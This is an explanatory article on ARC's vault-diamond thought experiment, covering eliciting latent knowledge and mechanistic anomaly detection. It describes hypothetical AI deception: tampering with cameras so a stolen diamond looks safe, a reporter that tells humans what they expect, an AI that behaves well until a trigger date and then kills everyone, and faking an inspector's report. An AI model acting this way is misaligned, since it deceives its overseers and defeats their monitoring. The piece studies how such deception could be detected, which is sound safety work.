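# Explaining why an AI agent's actions make a vault diamond look safe on camera

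## The diamond, the cameras and the guarding AI

The vault diamond is a thought experiment in AI safety research. An AI system runs the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owners can see the diamond only through cameras. The cameras almost always show it in place, but viewers cannot tell from the footage alone whether the diamond is still there or something made the cameras show a diamond that is gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented the example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* as a simplified case of a problem they expected to grow as AI systems became more powerful.

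The diamond stands for people. Christiano and colleagues imagine a world where AI systems make many of the important decisions and every sensor shows humans who look safe and content. The footage could be accurate, but the data might not come from the cameras at all, a camera might point at a moving picture of a person, or the people on screen might be actors trained to look happy. A diamond is easier to reason about than a human life, mainly because "is it still in the room?" has a plain answer even when nobody could follow the events that led to it. Christiano and colleagues keep to questions of that kind and set aside borderline cases. They think this may be enough for safety, since people whom an AI keeps safe can work out harder questions about what they want later.

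The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as humans intend. Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. ARC also once housed ARC Evals, which became the separate organisation METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page. ARC Evals evaluated AI models and had no part in the vault research.

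### How the system chooses a plan

Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other machinery that acts on the room). The actuators work together in ways complicated enough to stop very sophisticated robberies. No human knows how to operate all of them well, so the owners train an AI system to do it.

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which no programmer sets by hand. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on a set of examples (the training set), measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the developers stop training and use the model on new cases, a stage called deployment. The procedure does not require anyone to understand what the weights compute,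 so a model can do very well on the training set for reasons that nobody knows, and those reasons may no longer hold in deployment.

The SmartVault is built around one such model, the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. People watch forecast footage and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, so the system can score far more action sequences than people could review. A search procedure then goes through many possible sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the best score.

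People can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too intricate. This is part of the system's appeal, because it can defeat robbers in ways its owners would never have found. However, the owners can judge a plan they can't follow only by its predicted camera images.

### One picture, two outcomes

Suppose a robber is approaching the vault and the search finds two plans. In the lock plan, the vault bolts the door and the robber gives up. In the screen plan, a long string of actuator commands lowers a screen in front of the camera, showing a perfect image of the diamond, and the robber walks in and takes the real one.

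| | Lock plan | Screen plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the diamond | It stays on its pedestal | The robber leaves with it |
| What the predictor forecasts | Footage of a diamond on its pedestal | Footage of a diamond on its pedestal |
| How people judge the footage | Good | Good |

The screen plan is sensor tampering, which means making the cameras or other sensors show a safe diamond when it is not safe. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake deceives the owners just as well without touching the camera. The predictor's task is to forecast footage, and both forecasts are correct.

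Let *o* be the footage so far, *a* a plan, P(*o*, *a*) the footage that the predictor forecasts, and R the rating that people give to footage. The score of a plan is then R(P(*o*, *a*)). If the lock plan and the screen plan lead to the same forecast, they get the same score. More attentive judges would improve R, but they still could not tell the plans apart because they would be rating identical footage.

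The two plans don't always tie. Suppose the lock stops nine robbers in ten, while the screen shows a diamond every time. If a diamond on camera counts as 1 and an empty pedestal as 0, the lock plan averages 0.9 and the screen plan averages 1, so a search for high scores picks the screen plan. The developers could instead drop the search and train an agent, a model that chooses the actions itself, by reinforcing whatever behaviour led to good footage. The same problem would arise, because footage from the screen plan also earns the reward.

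Because real forgeries have flaws, the owners could try to catch one by installing more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they object to relying on them. A strong system may be able to fake every sensor at once even if a weak one can't, and the owners would have no principled way of knowing when a system had become strong enough. It would also be odd for them to buy equipment to protect the diamond from their own guard. Sending a person to look inside adds one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and fakes the visitor's report.

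The goal of producing good footage does not rule out tampering, though this doesn't show that a given system would tamper. The owners could refuse to build any system that picks plans they cannot understand, but Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems will be very effective and that somebody will deploy them anyway.

### Getting an answer out of the predictor

The 2021 proposal starts from the observation that the predictor must take the screen into account to forecast correctly what the camera will show once the screen is down. Its internal computation must therefore differ somewhere between the lock plan and the screen plan, even though the final images match. Christiano and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for information like this, which the model uses but which does not appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report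 it. The owners could then reject the plan based on a truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", without learning how the tampering worked.

An obvious first attempt is to attach a question-answering part, the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation. The developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is so clumsy that people always notice. They hope it will also answer truthfully in hard cases.

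Two very different reporters would pass this training. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal account of the room into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for instance, the direct translator would find the diamond's location and check whether it is inside the vault. The other is the human simulator, which takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would believe after watching it. In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ on the screen plan, where the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training set make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so achieves a lower loss than the direct translator.

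Better training data solves part of the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage with what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would fail on this footage. A reporter that imitates an unusually thorough onlooker, one who checks for every software weakness a human operator could have thought of, would pass but still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also considered AI assistants that improve the labellers' understanding, and penalties for reporters that are too complex or use too much computation. For each, they found a conceivable case in which training would still produce the wrong reporter, though they regarded some of the penalties as promising.

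They chose this standard deliberately. One researcher proposes a training method, and another looks for any coherent story in which it fails. If there is one, the method goes back for revision. These stories are hypothetical, so they show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often a real reporter would go wrong. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that ELK can be solved to this standard. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

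### From answers to reasons

ARC's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) instead proposes to find out why the predictor forecasts a diamond, without relying on a reporter's answers. The forecast can be explained in two quite different ways. One explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and in reality a diamond that nobody touches stays put. This is true but of little use to the owners. The reality the predictor has to match is what the cameras record, so the same training would also lead a good predictor to forecast a diamond after the screen plan.

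The alternative is a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for the model's behaviour in terms of its weights and inputs. After training, the weights and the input determine what the model computes, regardless of how the weights came about. ARC therefore argues that it should be possible to explain the forecast from the computation alone. The computation is also where one would look for the difference between a diamond that stayed and a faked picture, since it has to represent the screen only when the picture is faked.

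ARC does not need people to be able to understand its explanations, which it calls heuristic explanations. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described the plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025). An automatic procedure would build the explanation while the model trains, using a mathematical language that ARC hoped to create. No human would understand the result, but another program would use it, much as a route planner uses a table of road distances that nobody reads through. ARC does not rely on human readers because a method that needs people to understand everything inside a model would fail once models became large and strange enough.

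Matolcsi left ARC because the plan had come to seem unworkable to him, and the posts are largely about its obstacles. ARC still supported the writing and recommended the posts to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi again changes what is to be explained. The 2022 question concerned a predictor and the images it forecasts, whereas Matolcsi asks why the actions of an agent trained to protect the diamond usually lead to cameras showing the diamond safe. In the setting described by the companion post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), researchers first assemble a clean training set, a large and varied collection of episodes prepared so that tampering does not occur. In all of these the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, so a good explanation of the agent's success has to include that fact. Later, in deployment, the agent might take the diamond and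 doctor the footage.

Explaining an agent's success on camera involves more than explaining a predictor's forecast. Given the inputs, everything that produces the forecast lies inside the model, but the agent's success also depends on things outside the model, such as the strength of the door, the robber's skill and how the cameras work.

The explanation is meant to let a program check whether a new picture of a safe diamond came about in the same way as the pictures in the clean training set. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC also hopes to use the explanation to estimate how likely a model is to do something disastrous that is too rare to turn up in tests.

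Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a realistic agent. ARC is still looking for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026) and has since revised parts of the plan that Matolcsi described.

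## Stating exactly what has to be explained

"The diamond looks safe" is a person's judgment about some footage. A mathematical explanation needs something more precise to explain, so we first have to describe what is on the screen.

### The pattern on the cameras

The Alignment Research Center points to three features of the footage. First, the images look like a diamond on a pedestal, though very few arrangements of their millions of pixels would. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a million pixels could form 2^1,000,000 different images. Second, the cameras film from different angles, and their images differ only in the way that views of one solid object would. Third, the diamond keeps its position and appearance from frame to frame, as if it were the same diamond throughout.

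These three relations hold between neighbouring pixels, between cameras, and between frames. A process that set each pixel separately would almost never produce them, so something must account for them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* proposes that, in ordinary cases, the model forecasts coherent readings because it predicts that the sensors will reflect coherent structure in the world. Forecasts of tampered footage are also coherent, but only because somebody designed the fake to look that way. Explaining why a forecast is coherent could therefore distinguish the two cases even when they look identical on screen.

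Suppose the owners used a single yes/no reading instead, such as a lamp that glows green while a sensor detects the diamond. The lamp is green in almost every episode, so "the lamp is stuck" fits the record nearly as well as any account that mentions a diamond. A forger would also have only that one reading to fake. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* raises a similar concern when it discusses how an AI might recognise a real strawberry by its shape, colour, seeds and flavour. The method needs observations strict enough that very few fakes in the training data pass all of them. A richer pattern leaves fewer rival explanations and makes accidental fakes rarer, though it can't exclude a perfect forgery.

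### A forecast and an outcome

The pattern can appear in a predictor's forecast or in the footage that real cameras record after an agent acts. These are different facts and need different explanations.

In the predictor version, we have to explain why a particular computation so often outputs images of a diamond when run on a particular collection of inputs. The world affects the explanation only through those inputs. For instance, if most of the footage fed to the predictor starts with a diamond on the pedestal, the explanation may use that as a fact about the inputs.

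In the agent version, the agent receives footage *o* and chooses an action A(*o*). Let W(*o*, *a*) be the footage that the world outside the model produces after action *a*. In the predictor version, we have to explain why P(*o*, *a*) shows a diamond, and in the agent version, why W(*o*, A(*o*)) does. The owners have the program P, but nobody has a program for W, and the owners learn about W only by watching what happens.

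The agent version also requires explaining why the agent picks plans that work. Explaining a predictor's forecast doesn't require this, because the predictor takes the plan as given. The explanation of the agent's success also has to be right about the world. If a predictor wrongly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, its forecast can still be explained correctly, but there is no success on camera to explain.

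The owners could use the predictor in place of the world and ask why P(*o*, A(*o*)) shows a diamond. This would again be a question about a computation, but the answer would explain the predicted footage and would apply to real footage only to the extent that the predictor was accurate.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) sets different standards for the model and for the world. The account of the model must be mechanistic, while researchers may learn about the world from samples. For example, they have to count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because no analysis of its weights could establish that. ARC treats the two differently because training has heavily optimised the weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way. This argument is weaker for the vault than for homework questions, because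 the world around this agent includes robbers who try to fool people. It is also hard to explain what robbers achieve without goal-based steps, which explain an event by a competent agent wanting it to happen.

### The function, its mean and its variance

Both versions fit a set-up from the Alignment Research Center. Let X be the set of possible inputs and let *f* assign a number to each input. In the predictor version, *f* runs the model and then measures some property of its output. The simplest choice is *f*(x) = 1 if the forecast shows a safe diamond and 0 if it doesn't. In the agent version, the measurement also depends on how the world responds to the model's output, so the owners can record *f* for episodes that took place but cannot calculate it from the weights alone.

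Let D be the training set, the collection of episodes whose pattern needs explaining. The mean of *f* on D, E[*f*], is the share of episodes in which the diamond looks safe. The variance, E[(*f* − E[*f*])²], is the average squared distance from that mean. For a yes/no quantity with mean *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*). If the diamond looks safe in 99.9% of episodes, the mean is 0.999 and the variance is 0.999 × 0.001, or 0.000999.

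A camera jammed on a picture of the diamond would be enough to explain the mean, or why the diamond is visible so often. Because its picture never changes, it could not explain the variance, or why the diamond is visible in some episodes and missing in others. ARC's set-up concentrates on the variance because the later test is whether a new case departs from the average for the same reasons that cases in D do.

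Everything here has an exact definition except the word "explain". ARC had no adequate definition in 2022, and in 2026 it reported that nobody had yet turned the idea of a good result arising "for the wrong reasons" into a precise mathematical conjecture. Christiano still expects explanations of observed regularities to help developers write training objectives in terms of what causes those regularities. But *Returning to ARC* adds that the organisation has spent little time on this lately, because finding any explanation at all is probably the harder step.

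### Two sensors that change together

Adding a second kind of sensor makes it easier to see what has to be explained. The Alignment Research Center proposed a miniature vault on a grid, with walls, movable rocks, and a diamond resting on a pressure plate that measures the weight on it. Two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot moves around for 200 steps, then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict all the readings from the starting layout and the robot's moves. The readings can look right because the diamond stayed put, or because there were diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate.

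The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the full-sized vault has one camera and one pressure plate, and the owners record a million episodes. The camera shows a missing diamond in 0.1% of them, and the plate reads light in 0.1%. If the two readings were independent, they would occur together in 0.1% of 0.1% of episodes, which is one in the million. Instead, they occur together in about 0.1%, or 1,000 episodes. The table shows the simplest case, where they always coincide.

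| What the sensors report | Episodes expected if unrelated | Episodes observed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond missing on camera and plate light | 1 | 1,000 |
| Diamond missing on camera only | 999 | 0 |
| Plate light only | 999 | 0 |
| Diamond visible and plate normal | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The thousandfold excess in the top row needs a common cause. In honest data, the cause is that the diamond is gone. The figures alone don't establish this, since a shared wiring fault could produce the same table. The pair of readings can also help locate the diamond in the chain of causes, which matters when the owners check a new case.

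The example is modeled on one in ARC's discussion of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In ARC's example, two sensors each fire on 0.1% of time steps, but one fires exactly 100 steps after the other a hundred times as often as it would by chance. The hidden cause is a glider, a small pattern of cells that travels between them.

Covariance measures how far two readings vary together. For the vault, it is the rate at which both sensors report a missing diamond minus the rate expected if the sensors were independent: 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999. The subtraction removes the joint reports that chance alone would produce. ARC observes the same of the two Game of Life sensors, where coincidences add to the number of joint firings but not to the correlation. A researcher who explains the covariance therefore does not have to explain the coincidences.

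This method needs some thefts in the data. Each sensor scores 1 for "missing" and 0 for "present", and its average score is 0.001. The covariance is the average, over all episodes, of the product of the two sensors' differences from that average. The product is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, for a theft and 0.000001 for an ordinary episode, so the thousand thefts account for 99.9% of the covariance. With no thefts, neither reading would ever change, the covariance would be zero, and the record would look the same as one from two jammed sensors.

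Training data with no failures is therefore a poor starting point for this calculation. In Matolcsi's description in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the agent always succeeds on camera in the training data. Taken literally, that would remove the correlation in the table, although finer correlations would remain, such as when a passing shadow darkens two camera images at once. The thefts in the data also have to be ones where the diamond is gone and both sensors report it.

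### Why training history is not an answer

The fact that the developers trained the predictor to match reality does not explain the thousandfold excess. As the Alignment Research Center argues for forecasts in general, the weights determine the model's outputs, however those weights were produced. The forecasts would be the same if somebody had typed in the same numbers by accident.

Predictors trained on the same footage can all forecast a steady diamond but work very differently. One might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic and apply a rule that objects keep their properties. A more complex one might simulate light reflecting from stable arrangements of atoms, and so predict a steady diamond without any rule about objects. The owners have to know how their own predictor usually arrives at a picture of the diamond before they can find where it arrives at a faked one differently.

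Good behaviour in training can also depend on a condition that an explanation based on training history leaves out. Filan (2023) and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, discussed an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and then kills everyone. Training stops at day 40. It is true that training rewarded good behaviour, but that explanation omits the date. An explanation based on how the AI works has to include the check, because the AI behaves well only when the check finds that the date is before day 50. So it must also include the fact that the date was always before day 50 during training. That condition can fail later, and a program can test whether it still holds.

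### The clean training set

The approach assumes that in D, whenever the camera shows the diamond, it is in the vault. The readings can't confirm this, because a theft in which the robber faked both sensors would look the same as the other 999,000 episodes in the table's bottom row. The owners have to rely on how they produced the episodes to know that the assumption holds.

One source of trustworthy data is the easy cases that Christiano and colleagues proposed for training the reporter, in which a weak AI runs the vault. The owners could discard any episodes with clumsy tampering. This suits the predictor version, because a predictor can learn to forecast the results of anyone's plans. But the agent version's training set has to show the capable agent choosing its own actions, and people may be unable to follow those episodes. The owners could seal the cameras off from the agent, but then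 the data would come from a different vault from the one in deployment.

The set D must be varied as well as clean. If nobody in D ever tries to steal the diamond, a complete explanation could say that nothing disturbed it and never mention locks or defences. D therefore needs attempted robberies that the agent foiled, and the correlation above also requires some that succeeded.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows for a small chance of tampering on the training distribution, which is the process that generates the episodes. This process could produce tampering occasionally even if none turned up in the sample. ARC asks the owners to choose a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering, or of any other bad reason for the diamond to look safe, on that distribution.

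A large sample helps limit that possibility. Xu told Filan that if a million samples contain no bad behaviour, its rate cannot be much higher than one in a million. If the true rate were three in a million, the chance of a million clean episodes would be (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000, or about 5%. This reasoning covers new episodes only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also relies on somebody noticing any tampering, which the vault's owners may be unable to do. Xu called the clean set "something I want to assume" and left open whether the assumption was reasonable.

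Matolcsi doubts that a training set can be both diverse enough and free of misbehaviour by the AI. A footnote in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* calls this probably impossible. Making the set more diverse also makes it harder to keep free of misbehaviour, since every new kind of robbery gives a capable agent new chances to act in ways that people can't check. If tampering got into the training set D more often than the owners believed, a good explanation of D would include tampering among the usual reasons for the diamond to look safe.

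## Building the explanation from parts

Once the owners have a pattern to explain and a set of episodes that shows it, they can start by assuming that no two parts of the system are related, which is almost certainly too simple. They calculate how often the pattern should occur under that assumption. If the result is far from the observed rate, they identify one way in which two parts are related and recalculate with that relation included. They repeat this until the estimate is close to the observed rate. The relations they identified make up the explanation. In ARC's plan, a program carries out these steps.

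*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this way of reasoning, which mathematicians already use informally. Its opening example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around 10,000, roughly one number in 9.2 is prime. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, but if the two facts are unrelated, both should be prime for about one *x* in 85, since 9.2 × 9.2 is about 85. This multiplication applies the presumption of independence, which sets the average of the product of two quantities, E[XY], equal to E[X] × E[Y] until somebody points out a connection between X and Y.

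If *x* is a prime larger than 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections between the two numbers lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%. The same rule also gives one in 85 for *x* and *x* + 1, but one of those numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both are prime. The estimate makes no allowance for unnoticed connections, so a simple fact like this one can overturn it.

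### Why not a proof

A proof would be safe from that kind of surprise, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a predictor that simulates physics, that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. The parts of a large network affect one another slightly in many accidental ways. A proof has to cover all of them and allow for the worst case wherever it can't determine an effect.

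Suppose 100 accidental effects could each shift a probability by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof must allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total shift of up to 1. That bound rules out nothing, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their typical total is no more than about 0.1.

ARC gives an example from a network that recognises images, in which one neuron that responds to curves feeds another in a later layer that does the same. To guarantee that the later neuron fires, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who study such networks normally assume that none does unless somebody finds one. A heuristic explanation uses the same assumption by default.

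The same difficulty arises in physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls set moving in random directions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, and ask whether most of them will be on the left half 20 seconds later. Describing the positions and velocities of all the balls takes 60 numbers. If the balls are unrelated, we only need to follow the four numbers of a typical ball, which after 20 seconds is almost equally likely to be on either half. A proof would also have to cover every exception, such as balls that all start parallel to the centre line and never cross it.

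Researchers have compared the two approaches on one small network, trained to find the largest of several numbers. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound, and shorter proofs gave looser ones. ARC then wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximated the accidental effects instead of bounding them, and reports that its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. The comparison is a little unfair to the proofs, because their bounds are guaranteed to hold and ARC's estimates are not guaranteed to be right.

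Sampling also avoids proofs, and it gives very good estimates of common events. But the owners have already sampled a million episodes by recording them, and they still don't know why the diamond looks safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling works equally well on a program whose code is too scrambled to read. Its results therefore can't depend on understanding how the program works.

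### The heuristic estimator

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. ARC would like a counterpart for revisable arguments, which it calls a heuristic estimator and writes as G. This hypothetical algorithm takes an exactly defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π, and outputs G(Y | π), a best estimate of Y in light of those arguments. Unlike a proof checker, which establishes nothing about a statement until it receives a valid proof, G always gives an estimate, even with no arguments.

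ARC illustrates this with the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after their decimal points. Before anyone works out a root, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so G should estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. Now let π₁₀₁ be a calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. G replaces one 4.5 with a 5 and leaves the other nineteen alone:

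G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

A further calculation, π₁₀₂, shows that the digit for √102 is 4, and the estimate returns to 90:

G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) = 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

With all twenty calculations, G gives the exact answer.

G does not look for arguments itself. It also doesn't treat the digits as a sample and infer from the 5 that the remaining ones are probably high. Each argument changes only the part of the sum it is about. ARC wants this restriction because it is interested in what follows from the structure of a calculation, and a trend in the results is evidence of structure but doesn't show what the structure is.

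The true total is 78, so the calculation for √101, though correct, moved the estimate slightly the wrong way. Choosing which calculations to submit could distort the estimate much more. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Submitting only those nine calculations would bring G to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, even though each one is correct. Christiano and colleagues discuss this weakness at length, and found that letting two opponents take turns choosing arguments does not fix it. They think the problem may be serious only for badly behaved quantities, such as certain infinite sums. Even so, a program that builds the vault's explanation shouldn't simply collect whatever arguments push the estimate towards the observed rate.

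No known estimator meets all of ARC's requirements. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions and knew of no estimator that met them all. For example, the estimate for X + Y should equal the estimate for X plus the estimate for Y, irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and a quantity proven never to be negative should not get a negative estimate. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the idea that G should be unable to predict its own errors. After π₁₀₁, for instance, G's estimate of what it will estimate after π₁₀₂ should still be 90.5. ARC found problems with every exact version of this requirement it tried and left the question open.

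### Following averages through a network

ARC has partial methods for neural networks that give some idea of how G might work. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest type of network, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. An estimator can start from a description of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, what values the units will tend to have, without running the network on any actual input.

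The crudest version, mean propagation, keeps only the average of each value. This is exact for sums, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For products, it relies on the presumption of independence and multiplies the averages. Christiano and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two independent inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is the product of *z*₁ + *z*₂ and 1 + *z*₂. These factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the average output as 0 × 1 = 0.

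The true average is 1. Both factors contain *z*₂, so they tend to be high or low together. Covariance propagation accounts for this by tracking the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair, as well as the means. The input *z*₁ appears in only one factor and the constant 1 never varies, so the covariance of the two factors is the variance of *z*₂, which is 1. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which here is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

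The example came out exactly right because it stopped after one product. If the output went on to a further product, the estimator would need to know how three values vary together, and covariances describe only pairs. Christiano and colleagues handle this by assuming that the values jointly follow a bell curve, which amounts to assuming that no three of them have any connection beyond what their pairs account for. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups. Their most general version, cumulant propagation, can track connections within groups of any size and treats those it doesn't track as zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes such methods as alternating between a deduction step, which carries out one stage of the calculation exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result to keep the description from growing too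 large.

A network with a million internal values has about 500 billion pairs of values, too many to track. In the version that Christiano and colleagues call sparse covariance propagation, the argument π is therefore a list of the pairs worth tracking, and we point out a piece of structure by adding a pair to the list. The estimator sets the covariance of every other pair to zero.

Setting the rest to zero can produce impossible results. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the list includes the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z), each with covariance 0.9, but not (X, Z). The estimator then calculates the variance of X − 2Y + Z as −1.2, but a variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Since X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, they are probably correlated with each other too. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives a variance of 0.42, which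 is possible. Christiano and colleagues could make this kind of repair for pairs, but they knew of no way to do it for larger groups without an explosion in computing time.

The method has since made progress on networks that have not been trained. *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced ARC's narrower goal of beating random sampling at estimating what neural networks output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies networks with very many units per layer and randomly chosen weights. It reports that cumulant propagation estimated their average output more accurately than sampling did, in theory and in practice. The guarantee in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is for the average over random weights as the layers become ever wider, so it doesn't ensure a good estimate for any particular network.

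An agent that guards a vault is a trained network, not a random one, and its owners need an explanation of what training has put into its weights. In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher describes how one approach could cover both kinds of network. ARC now pictures a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where *m* is the amount of computing the estimator may use and π is the explanation it is given. For a random network, π can be empty because there is no structure to point out. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, the researcher hopes for one explanation of about the same size, built up during training, that helps with all sorts of questions about the network. ARC has shown that the starting guess works on random networks, but still has to show that it can add the learned structure.

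### A glider between two sensors

ARC works through the whole procedure on the two sensors in the Game of Life, with made-up but reasonable figures. Each sensor, A or B, monitors one grid cell and fires when it is alive. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% of 0.1% of time steps, or 0.0001%. The observed rate of this A–B pattern is 0.01%, a hundred times higher.

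Scientists who know nothing about the rules of the game have trained a model that reproduces these readings. Internally, the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the two sensors' readings. The explanation needs to show why this calculation so often produces A–B patterns.

The explanation starts by treating all cells as independent. The rules then give each cell a 5% chance of being alive after one step, which is exactly right because the starting cells are independent. The same calculation gives about 0.75% for the second step, which is much too low because neighbouring cells now depend on some of the same starting cells. If continued, the calculation predicts that almost everything dies out right away. It includes no reason for A and B to fire together, so the estimate for the pattern stays at 0.0001%.

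The next move is to point out the glider. This arrangement of five live cells reappears after every four steps, shifted one cell along the diagonal, so it covers the 25 cells between the sensors in 100 steps. The new argument has three parts:

| Part of the argument | Estimate | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| The random starting grid happens to contain a glider | About 0.004% per cell | Too low, because gliders can also form later |
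| The cells on the glider's path are empty | Fairly likely | Too high, because groups of live cells often settle and stay |
| The glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later | Follows from the rules | None |

Together they give a rate of about 0.004% for A–B patterns, which is 40 times the estimate that assumes independence and 40% of the observed rate.

The shortfall of 0.006 percentage points reflects everything the argument leaves out, including some gliders, so it doesn't follow that gliders cause only 40% of the patterns. ARC lists two other ways for the pattern to occur. The sensors can fire by coincidence, with a probability of 0.0001%, or an acorn, a small arrangement that spreads outwards for a long time, might appear between them and set both off, with a probability of perhaps 0.000001%. Together these would fill less than 2% of the gap. Gliders that form after the start are a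 much more likely explanation for the gap, and the obvious thing to add to the argument next. The argument will also have to account for leftover live cells, which will lower the estimate.

The known errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so they could in principle cancel, and the estimate would then match the observed rate even though the explanation was incomplete. A match is therefore a weak test of an explanation with several rough steps, and a mismatch doesn't show that its main idea is wrong. ARC did not try to close the gap because the example needed only the main idea. The owners of a vault would need a more complete explanation. If theirs accounted for 40% of the pictures of a safe diamond, tampering could explain many of the other 60%.

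### The links of the vault

In the predictor version of the vault, whatever carries the diamond from one moment to the next inside the model takes the place of the glider. Suppose the predictor simulates physics. Strong forces hold the diamond's atoms in place, so small everyday disturbances don't change their arrangement. Light reflected from the atoms forms an image of a diamond on each camera. Successive frames match because the arrangement stays the same, and views from different angles agree because the cameras catch light from the same atoms. One lasting arrangement of atoms therefore accounts for all three features of the footage. Nearly everything else in the simulation, such as drifting dust and jostling air, can stay in the explanation as unrelated background.

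A simpler predictor might store an entry for "diamond", with a position and an appearance, and a rule that copies the entry from each time step to the next. A drawing routine turns the entry into one image for each camera. This explanation is shorter but has the same form, because all the images still come from something that persists.

For an agent, the explanation has to begin earlier, with the robber and the agent's response. The Alignment Research Center drew a small causal diagram of the vault in which the diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. With the agent's own choice added, and the pressure plate as a second sensor, the chain has these links:

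| Link | What leads to what | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A robber appears in the footage → the agent orders the door bolted | In the agent's weights |
| Defence | The agent orders the door bolted → the robber fails to reach the diamond | In the vault |
| Quiet | No robber comes → nobody touches the diamond | In the world outside |
| Persistence | Nobody removes the diamond → it stays on its pedestal | In the vault |
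| Camera | The diamond is on its pedestal → the cameras show it | In the vault |
| Plate | The diamond is on its pedestal → the plate reads its normal weight | In the vault |
| Agreement | The diamond is there in some episodes and gone in others → the camera and plate readings change together | In the vault |
| Forgery | Somebody tampers with the sensors → the camera and plate look normal | In the vault |

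An invented example shows how the method adds the response link. In a million episodes, robbers come in 1% and the agent bolts the door in 1%. A bolted door stops nine robbers in ten, and an open door stops none. If bolting had nothing to do with robbers, only 100 of the 10,000 robbers would meet a bolted door, which would stop 90 of them and leave 9,910 thefts. But the record contains only 1,000. The response link is that the agent bolts the door whenever a robber appears. With this link added, all 10,000 robbers meet a bolted door, 9,000 of them fail, and the estimate falls to the observed 1,000.

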